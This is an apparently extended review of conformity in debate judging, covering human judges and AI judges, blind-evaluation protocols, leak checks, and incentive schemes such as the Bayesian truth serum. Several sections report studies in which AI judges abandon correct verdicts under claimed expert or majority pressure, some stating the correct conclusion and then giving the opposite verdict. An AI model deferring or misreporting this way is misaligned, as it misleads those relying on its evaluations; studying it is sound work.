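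The judges were also much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they were given the correct answer. The gap between their average ratings of correct and incorrect answers was 3.30 points with it and 1.59 without it. This help isn't available to a judge of the hospital debate, since nobody can supply the correct answer.

### An expert's note

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when told that an expert disagrees. The judges decided whether another AI system had completed a task, such as moving records between databases, and could inspect the result themselves. After recording each judge's normal verdict, the researchers added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

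The study used four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models) and five sets of tasks. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived and still failed the work.

In further tests with Sonnet, a note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it, and confident notes had more effect than tentative ones. A note that named a source but gave no opinion had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

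Some deference is reasonable, since the judge doesn't know that the note is false and real experts are often right. The note led Sonnet to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, but also to change 18% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. When told not to defer to earlier reviews, Sonnet changed only 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts. As with human judges, deference is harder to justify on questions of value.

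### Claimed majorities and panels

Evidence about majorities is mixed. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models as judges on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI, and challenged the judge after each verdict. The table shows how often the judge changed its verdict after one challenge.

| Challenge | Two-way verdicts reversed | Five-point ratings moved by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
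| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| A claim that three independent reviewers disagreed | 32.3% | 22.0% |

The invented reviewers had the largest effect on both scales. For comparison, trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers had picked difficult cases. In a check on one dataset, most kinds of pressure had smaller effects on ordinary cases, by 5 to 13 percentage points. When the correct label was known, most reversals moved away from it.

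In some tasks, which had no answer key, judges had to say whether a chatbot's replies on political topics hedged or refused to answer. After ten rounds of hearing that the reviewers disagreed, they reversed 54% of their binary verdicts on hedging and 69% on refusals, compared with 25% to 44% on safety and toxicity. But they also reversed 71% of their verdicts on whether AI had written a text, which does have a correct answer, so the lack of an answer key cannot fully explain the higher reversal rates.

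Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found much more resistance. Their judges compared two answers after reading that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse one. None of the five language models from 2026 showed bias by the paper's standard, which required clear evidence that the claim changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Five of eight "typed decision models" did. These are cheaper models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Two of them, built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while Qwen itself changed 6. Adapting a model for judging can therefore remove its resistance to majorities.

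Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Lukassen and colleagues used newer models and mentioned the majority before the judge had decided. Their majority was an anonymous crowd, whereas the Meta researchers invented reviewers who had supposedly looked at the case. A prompt that includes the hospital team's opinion seems closer to the invented reviewers, or to Brown and colleagues' expert, than to an anonymous crowd.

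A panel of different AI judges won't necessarily cancel out such a cue. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families does not make judges' errors independent if they share a prompt. It describes a panel with a formula in which the chance q that a judge is right varies between questions. If p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ the correlation between their errors, q follows a beta distribution with parameters:

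α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

For example, suppose judges are right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Then α = 3 and β = 1. A very large panel gets a question right whenever q is above one half, which happens with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. If the errors were independent, the panel would almost never be wrong. Mentioning the team's opinion in a prompt that all the judges share is likely to raise the correlation.

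### Swapping one company's guidelines for another's

One result suggests that who writes an AI judge's instructions has little effect on its judgments. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked whether the responses of 16 models followed guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ahmed and colleagues report that switching between the companies' guidelines had a "relatively muted impact". Nearly all the judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.05 of the average for the three judges.

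This is weak evidence against conformity, because the researchers compared each judge with the other judges under the same guidelines. If all three had become much stricter under OpenAI's guidelines, each would still have been close to the group's average. Each set of guidelines also had its own test questions, so the judges never assessed the same response under two companies' rules.

Another result in the paper suggests that a guideline's wording can decide a verdict. OpenAI's guideline on dangerous situations called for disclaimers and only generic advice, so all three judges failed responses that explained how to resuscitate someone who had collapsed beside a pool. The judges were following a stated rule, not conforming to the known views of an evaluator.

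Example verdicts may influence AI judges more than rules do. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples shown to an AI judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Unbalanced practice debates might therefore sway AI judges as well as human ones.

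### How far the human theory carries over

Tetlock attributed conformity to a desire for approval and a dislike of mental effort. A model judging a debate has no reputation to protect or contract to renew, but its training may have repeatedly rewarded answers that raters liked, and it may keep the resulting habits when nobody is rating it. If so, telling a model that the team will never see its verdict might not make it conform less, although the same promise gives a person less reason to conform.

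Low effort does not explain the two Claude judges' behaviour well. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each spoiled verdict with the judge's original run. The panel found that in 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then gave the expert's verdict instead. Both models were also more likely to defer to the expert when they investigated for longer, though the longer investigations may have been the harder ones. The open-weight models more often stopped looking early or invented evidence.

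The Claude judges resemble a hospital judge who finds the "no" case more convincing but votes "yes". This comparison assumes that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its verdict, but Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not.

Finding out how a judge would decide without the debate team's view in mind is easier with a model than with a person. People who have heard the view may keep it when they vote in private, but a model starting afresh has no memory of an earlier prompt. A team could therefore run its judge once with the team's view in the prompt and once without. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly asks a model to judge an unnamed person's opinion, then examines the model's response to a user who holds that opinion.

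Conformity is harder to distinguish from following instructions in a model than in a person, because developers train models to do what their prompts say. Carro and colleagues found that debate led people to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. But they had told some AI judges to hold a belief and take it into account, so a judge that stuck to the belief was partly following instructions. Following instructions cannot explain all of the conformity, because the judge in Brown and colleagues' study responded more to claims about what was true than to instructions about what to check.

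Measurements of sycophancy in conversation may overstate how much debate judges conform to known views. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 models discussed matters of opinion with simulated users. When the user asked for the model's opinion directly, the share of replies that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% over the conversation. A debate judge normally reads one prompt and gives one verdict, so it doesn't face repeated pressure to agree.

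### Judging the same debate many times

The randomized test that would need hundreds of human judges is much easier to run on a model, because a model can judge the same debate repeatedly with no memory of earlier readings. Researchers can take the hospital transcript and add a sentence saying that the reviewers favour yes, then replace it with one saying that they favour no. They should also try a sentence that mentions the reviewers but not their opinion, in case any extra sentence affects the verdict.

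Models sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes due to chance:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the prompt

If the reviewers' opinion changes 14 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 4, the excess is 10 in 100. The test should concentrate on close debates, where verdicts are more likely to change. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. The Meta researchers found that the best predictor of which verdicts would change was how evenly the nine judges had split beforehand.

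Typed decision models can also reveal influence that does not change the winner. With several kinds of cue, including claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. If the probability were a debater's reward, that shift would affect training even though the verdicts stayed the same.

Experiments with AI judges cost little. The typical language model in Lukassen and colleagues' study cost about $1.50 per 1,000 judgments. Even if judging a long debate cost ten times as much, 1,000 verdicts would cost $15. The people who judged the detective-story debates received at least $4.50 each, or at least $4,500 for 1,000 verdicts. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors in controversial criminal cases, and found that the political ideology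 assigned to a juror strongly affected how severely it judged. A similar experiment could vary the reviewers' ideology and keep the juror's fixed.

Researchers need to test several models on many transcripts, because even a thousand verdicts from one model come from only one judge. The test would also miss a bias the model learned from human verdicts. A model trained on verdicts from people who always sided with the yes team might choose yes whatever the prompt said about the reviewers, and so appear independent. To detect this, researchers would have to train two models on verdicts from separate human panels, one answering to reviewers who favored yes and the other to reviewers who favored no, then compare the models on the same debates.

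The results also cannot replace a test with people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* warns that an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a human one, particularly on subjective questions where the judge's prior beliefs matter. The Meta researchers did not test people with the same challenges they used on their models.

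## Blind evaluation and its alternatives

The most direct defence against conformity is to keep the judge from learning the research team's views. A team can also withhold information from its own reviewers and staff, and each of these measures prevents a different influence.

### What a team can hide, and from whom

| What the team hides | From whom | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
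| The evaluators' opinions | The judge | Reading the debate with their answer in mind | Guesses from the team's reputation, questions and feedback |
| The judge's identity | The evaluators | Rewards and penalties for a particular verdict | Any change in the judge's own opinion |
| The other verdicts | The judge, until the vote is final | Copying the majority | Guesses about the majority, and hints that every judge received |
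| Which side the team favours | Staff who brief and help the judges | Unintended hints in conversation | Hints in written material, and the staff's own opinions |

Hiding the evaluators' opinions probably helps most, because it works before the judge starts reading. The auditors in Wilks's study slanted the evidence more when they knew the partner's view in advance, and a judge can't slant a transcript towards an unknown view. Even partial secrecy helps, since in the model of a judge paid for agreement, the vaguer the judge's idea of the evaluator's view, the less that view affected the judge's report.

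Hiding judges' identities helps only at the voting stage. If the team sees that judge 47 voted no but doesn't know who judge 47 is, it can't drop that person for dissenting. But a judge who knew the team's opinion while reading the debate may sincerely favour yes by the time of the vote, and neither anonymity nor a private second vote would change that. Anonymity is also hard to maintain on a small panel, where a written reason that mentions twenty years on an intensive care ward almost identifies the judge.

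A panel that decides many debates should see no results until it has finished the last one. A judge who sees the panel's result after one debate may adjust the next vote to fit, as the skating judges in *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* did from one performance to the next.

In drug trials, the nurse handing out the tablets normally doesn't know which ones contain the drug. In the hospital debate, a coordinator who knows that the team favours yes might answer a question about survival rates at length and one about equal treatment in a sentence, without intending to signal anything. A coordinator who doesn't know the team's view can't pass it on. But unlike the nurse, the coordinator probably has an opinion on the question being debated, and a judge may mistake it for the team's. Randomly assigning judges to several coordinators at least keeps one person's opinion from reaching the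 whole panel.

### Why the judge still needs an audience

A team could go further and promise that nobody will ever ask a judge to explain a verdict. The judge would then have no reason to please anyone, but also much less reason to think carefully. People who expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know seem to think more carefully without changing their opinions, as in the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues.

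The hospital judge should therefore know that someone will read and may question the written reason, but should not know that person's views on hospital beds.

In Beck's interview with Tetlock, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Beck also mentions a finding from Tetlock's review that people explore a question more openly if they think the audience is well informed and wants accuracy. The team should therefore tell judges something about the reviewers' competence, though this can also hint at the reviewers' views. "A professor of health economics" sounds well informed, but also sounds like someone who counts years of life. "Two people who have taught medical ethics and have read the whole debate" reveals less about what the reviewers believe.

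Ploger's thesis suggests that the improvement in thinking may be unreliable, but the case for hiding the reviewers' opinions depends mainly on the students' attitudes having stayed the same.

### A protocol for the hospital debate

The following procedure combines all four kinds of secrecy and keeps the judge accountable.

1. Everyone who will review, pay or rehire judges privately writes down which answer they favour and how strongly. Someone outside the project keeps these notes sealed.
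2. Coordinators who haven't seen the notes handle all contact with the judges. They read the briefing from a script, answer questions in writing and send each answer to the whole panel.
3. Before recruiting anyone, the team shows the recruitment text, the question, the guidelines and the practice debates to about 50 outsiders and asks which answer the authors seem to want. If most of them name the same answer, the team rewrites the material and tries it on new people. A language model can screen early drafts for very little money, though it may notice different clues from the ones people notice.
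4. The coordinators tell the judges, truthfully, that two reviewers will read every written reason and may ask for a defence of it. Further work will depend on how well a judge reasons and not on the verdict. The reviewers will keep their opinions to themselves until the project ends.
5. Each judge receives a code number, which only the outsider can match to a name, and reads the transcript alone.
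6. The judge summarizes the best argument on each side, then votes, then writes a reason for the vote. The software locks each part before opening the next and shows nobody else's answers.
7. After the judge has finished, a new question appears: which answer do the reviewers favour, how sure is the judge, and what gave it away? The judge doesn't know about this question beforehand, because it would encourage a search for clues. A correct guess earns a small bonus once the project is over.
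8. The reviewers score the summaries before they see any votes, and read the reasons afterwards.
9. The outsider opens the sealed notes and compares the judges' guesses with them.

The last step is the leak check. Suppose the notes show that both reviewers favour yes. If the judges had no idea what the reviewers thought, about half should have guessed yes. With 100 judges, chance would produce 61 or more correct guesses, or 39 or fewer, only about 3.5% of the time. Very few correct guesses would also be a warning, because judges who share a wrong guess can conform to it just as easily.

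The check can miss a moderate leak. If 20 of the 100 judges know the reviewers' opinion and the other 80 guess at random, about 60 will answer correctly, which is just under the threshold. The check would miss a leak of this size more than half the time with 100 judges, and about a fifth of the time with 200. Such a leak would change the verdict only in a close debate, though. If those 20 judges would have split evenly but all vote yes because of what they know, the yes vote rises by 10 percentage points.

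Chance is also not quite the right standard, because judges can guess correctly without having seen any clues. A judge who finds the case for yes overwhelming may assume that any sensible reviewer agrees. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who feel better tend to guess that they received the drug. To allow for this, the team can show another group everything except the transcript and ask them the same question. If that group also guesses yes far more often than no, the remaining material or the team's name probably reveals the answer.

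The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose 50 judges vote yes, of whom 35 think the reviewers favour yes, and 50 vote no, of whom 35 think the reviewers favour no. Exactly half the guesses are correct whichever side the reviewers favour, so the panel passes. The judges may have assumed that the reviewers agreed with them. Or many may have voted to match the view they thought the reviewers held, and the panel passed only because their guesses were evenly split between yes and no.

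A failed check proves that judges knew or guessed the reviewers' opinion, but they may not have followed it. De Quidt and colleagues' participants mostly understood what the researchers wanted, even when this had little effect on their behavior. The judges' explanations of their guesses should help the team find and fix the leak before recruiting a new panel. If the team can't fix it, the randomized test with reviewers of opposite opinions would at least measure how much the reviewers' opinion affects the judges' decisions.

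### What secrecy cannot cover

Sealed notes don't hide what the team has already published. If the director has written articles in favour of counting years of life, a curious judge can find them in a few minutes. The team could recruit through a contractor, but research ethics rules generally require researchers to tell participants who is running a study, and a judge who wasn't told might try to guess who hired the contractor. A better solution is for two institutions with opposite reputations to run the debate together, so that their names don't suggest a single favoured answer.

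Long projects leak through feedback even if reviewers are careful. Suppose they comment only on procedure, but each comment still has a 55% chance of pointing towards the answer they favour. One such comment tells the judge almost nothing. After 100 independent comments, about 55 will have pointed one way and 45 the other, and a judge who started with no idea and kept count would be about 88% sure of the reviewers' opinion:

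odds = (55/45)^(55 − 45) ≈ 7.4 to 1

Few judges keep count, but people can pick up a pattern without counting, as Le and colleagues' product raters seem to have done. The team could regularly replace the reviewers with people who hold different opinions, limit how many debates each judge decides, or hold back all comments until the end. Holding back comments is the safest option but also the most wasteful, since judges who receive no feedback will keep making the same mistakes.

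Guidelines are harder still, because judges have to read them to follow them. If they contain a moral preference, the team can only remove it or admit it. The team could ask one person who favours yes and one who favours no to approve the wording before anyone sees the debate. The two may miss some hints, but each has a motive to look for those that favour the other side.

### What skaters' judges and central bankers did

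Anonymity also gives people less reason to do their job well. For example, when the ISU, figure skating's governing body, made marks anonymous after the 2002 scandal, it hoped to make vote-trading harder, because a judge could no longer check whether a partner had kept a bargain. But the change also prevented journalists and fans from spotting biased judges.

Zitzewitz couldn't see individual judges' marks either, so he compared the scores of skaters who had a compatriot on the panel with those of skaters who had none. The difference reflects both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge won through deals with colleagues. It grew slightly after the reform. The ISU made other changes at the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it didn't produce the improvement the ISU wanted.

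The ISU restored the judges' names at the start of the 2016–17 season, saying this would make it possible to trace "any bias". The home-country bias that BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* reported dates from after this change, so naming the judges did not eliminate it, though it let reporters measure it.

Being watched seems to reduce bias somewhat among ski jumping judges. Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner compared competitions that had spectators on site with those held without them during the Covid-19 lockdowns. Judges tend to favour athletes of their own nationality and athletes who have a compatriot on the panel, and they did so less when a crowd was present. The crowd had no power over a judge's career, so the presence of onlookers may be enough to restrain people. However, the lockdowns could also have changed other things about the competitions.

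Skating and ski-jumping judges have their own agendas, which publicity restrains. Judges who conform are responding to their audience, so publicity could do harm as well as good. Both effects appeared at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that full transcripts were in the archives. The central bank soon agreed to publish them, and later decided to publish transcripts of future meetings after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

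*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what 19 members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. Because the economy and the topics of discussion also changed over that time, the researchers looked at whether newer members, who still had a reputation to make, changed more than veterans did in the same meetings.

In the first of the meetings' two main parts, members present prepared views of the economy. After the change, newer members cited more numbers in this part. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, their use of numbers rose by 48% of the earlier average. They also raised topics that their colleagues did not.

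In the second part, members respond to the chair's proposal on interest rates. Here the newer members made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions relative to the veterans, again as a share of the earlier averages. They also kept closer to their colleagues' topics, and the estimated probability that they would voice no dissent rose by 3.5%. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

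The finding on dissent is the weakest of these results. It comes from a statistical model that estimates dissent from the topics a member discusses. When the researchers instead used another scholar's hand-coded record of dissents, the difference between newer members and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity. But the measure compares only topics, so a newcomer who had learned to anticipate what the chair would want to discuss next would also look influential, even though this is a kind of conformity.

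Even so, members prepared more thoroughly for the part of the meeting before anyone had made a proposal, and conformed once the chair had made one. A debate team would like the preparation without the conformity, which is a good argument for hiding the team's opinion while still holding the judge responsible for careful reading. Code numbers make this possible, because reviewers can track the quality of judge 47's work for months without knowing who judge 47 is.

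### Reviewing the reasoning

If the team's opinion is already public, the team can't hide it from judges and has to change what it rewards. One option is to assess how judges reason and ignore what they conclude. Tetlock and Mellers list standards that American intelligence agencies adopted for this purpose in 2007. These include describing how reliable sources are, expressing uncertainty properly, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives.

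Similar standards would work for the hospital debate, and a reviewer could apply them without having an opinion about who should get the bed. The reviewer could check whether the judge noticed that the survival figures for older patients came from a single hospital, clearly separated facts from moral judgment in the stated reason, and answered the losing side's best argument there.

People find an argument more convincing when they like its conclusion, so reviewers may score the conclusion without realizing it. For this reason, the protocol has them score the summaries of both sides before they see the vote. The team can also test its reviewers by writing pairs of equally careful and equally flawed reasons, one concluding yes and the other no, and mixing them in with the real ones. A reviewer who consistently scores the yes versions higher is giving higher marks to conclusions they agree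 with.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviews of process can become rituals in which people spend their energy convincing superiors that they are rigorous. Reviewers who think alike may also miss one another's errors. The hospital judge might learn that reviewers always like a long paragraph about uncertainty and add one to every verdict. This padding would waste everyone's time, but it would do less harm than guessing which verdict the team wants, because a judge can pad a yes or a no equally well.

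A more serious drawback is that the team can review only the judge's reasoning. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand forecasters were randomly assigned to different forms of accountability. Holding them responsible for outcomes had long-term benefits, although earlier research had suggested that it harms judgment. Tetlock and Mellers think it particularly helps dissenters, who may suffer for an unpopular forecast but can expect compensation if they turn out to be right. No outcome will ever prove a judge right for dissenting on hospital beds, so that judge depends entirely on the reviewers' fairness.

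### Reviewers who disagree with each other

The team could also make each judge answer to two reviewers, one known to favour yes and one known to favour no. This is meant to make conformity impossible, since no verdict will please both. The randomized test, by contrast, is meant to measure conformity, so it gives each judge reviewers on one side only.

*Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) tested how accountability to different audiences affects thinking about free trade. Some participants read strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other, while others read strong arguments on both sides. They then expected either to remain anonymous, to justify their views to a supporter of free trade, or to justify them to both a supporter and an opponent. People who had read strong arguments on both sides and expected to face both audiences showed the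 most complex thinking. A judge who hears a good debate and expects to be evaluated by reviewers with opposing views would be in much the same position.

But participants also tried to avoid deciding by passing the decision to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were willing to use ways out that took relatively more time and effort to avoid audiences that contradicted each other. In his interview with Beck, Tetlock similarly says that too many kinds of accountability at once can lead to "analysis paralysis".

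A debate judge has to name a winner, so they can't avoid conflict by proposing a compromise. They can still avoid it by asking a supervisor to decide, reporting 51% confidence every time, working slowly until someone else takes the case, or resigning. If the people who dislike conflict resign, the verdicts will come from those who enjoy it, who may also be atypical in other ways. The team should record who drops out and at which debate, and should count a request to be excused as a result, not as missing data.

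The two reviewers also need equal power, and the judge has to regard both as legitimate. If the reviewer who favours yes decides on contracts and the other only writes comments, only the first matters to the judge. On legitimacy, Beck quotes the review's observation that people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage. A judge who doesn't take the reviewer who favours no seriously might vote yes partly out of irritation.

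Using reviewers with opposing views is better than hiding the team's opinion when that opinion is well known or the project is long, because there is no secret to leak. For a short project by a team with no public record, hiding the opinion costs less and is less likely to drive judges away.

### Asking for accuracy

A much easier approach is to tell judges that accuracy matters more than agreement. In one experiment, psychologists primed participants to think about either getting along with others or being accurate, then gave them a business decision. All of them learned that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Only some expected to explain their decision to that person.

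Only participants who had both been thinking about accuracy and expected to explain themselves resisted the poor solution, and they made better decisions than everyone else. Those who had been thinking about accuracy but didn't have to explain themselves still conformed. This is another reason not to address conformity by no longer requiring judges to explain their decisions.

The result may not extend to the hospital debate, where "be accurate" has no clear meaning. The participants could notice that the recommended solution was bad, but a judge who examines the team's view of hospital beds will find a respectable moral position. A better instruction might be "Tell us which side persuaded you, even if you think we would disagree." Priming experiments in social psychology have also often failed to replicate, so a team shouldn't rely on a sentence in the briefing. Including one is easy, however,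 and the randomized test could show whether it works.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

The remaining alternative is to keep a bonus but stop paying for agreement. In 2004, the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec published a scoring rule, the "Bayesian truth serum", for questions with no answer key. Judges say which side won and also predict what share of the panel will choose each side. Each vote then earns:

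score = ln(share who gave this answer / share predicted for it)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the judges' predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the panel predicted, even if only a minority gave it. A separate part of the payment rewards judges for predicting well.

The rule relies on people's own opinions being a reasonable clue to what others think. A judge who favours "no" will expect more "no" votes than a judge who favours "yes" will. The first judge should therefore think the panel as a whole is underestimating the number of "no" votes, which makes "no" the better bet.

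Suppose all the judges start out believing that either 20% or 40% of a large panel honestly favours no, and that both are equally likely. A judge who favours no takes their own view as evidence for the 40% figure, raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and predicts 33% no votes. A judge who favours yes lowers that probability to 3/7 and predicts 29%. If the true figure is 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions for no is 30.4%, so a no vote scores ln(0.40/0.304), or about 0.27. The other scores are calculated the same way.

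| Vote | Score if 40% favour no | Score if 20% favour no | Expected score for a judge who favours no | Expected score for a judge who favours yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.27 | −0.39 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Yes | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

Both judges do better by voting honestly, even though both are certain that "no" will lose. A bonus for matching the majority would have led both to vote "yes". Unlike Ewerhart and Schmitz's kind of contract, the rule doesn't require the team to know how large anyone's errors are.

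The method requires judges to start from similar beliefs, learn from their own opinions in the same way, expect one another to be honest, and care more about the score than about the team's approval. The panel must also be large enough that one vote does not affect the shares.

A hint from the team can break the third assumption. Suppose the panel predicts 30% no votes, but a remark at the briefing moves some judges to yes and only 20% vote no. Yes is surprisingly common and earns ln(0.80/0.70), or 0.13, while no earns −0.41. A judge who suspects that colleagues have taken the hint, and that most of the panel hasn't foreseen this, can make money by voting yes too.

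Prelec's rule rewards judges for reporting the opinion they hold when they vote, however they formed it. If a judge came to favour yes because the team's known opinion influenced how they read the transcript, yes is still their honest report, and the rule rewards it. A team that adopts the rule therefore still has to keep its opinion from the judges while they read.
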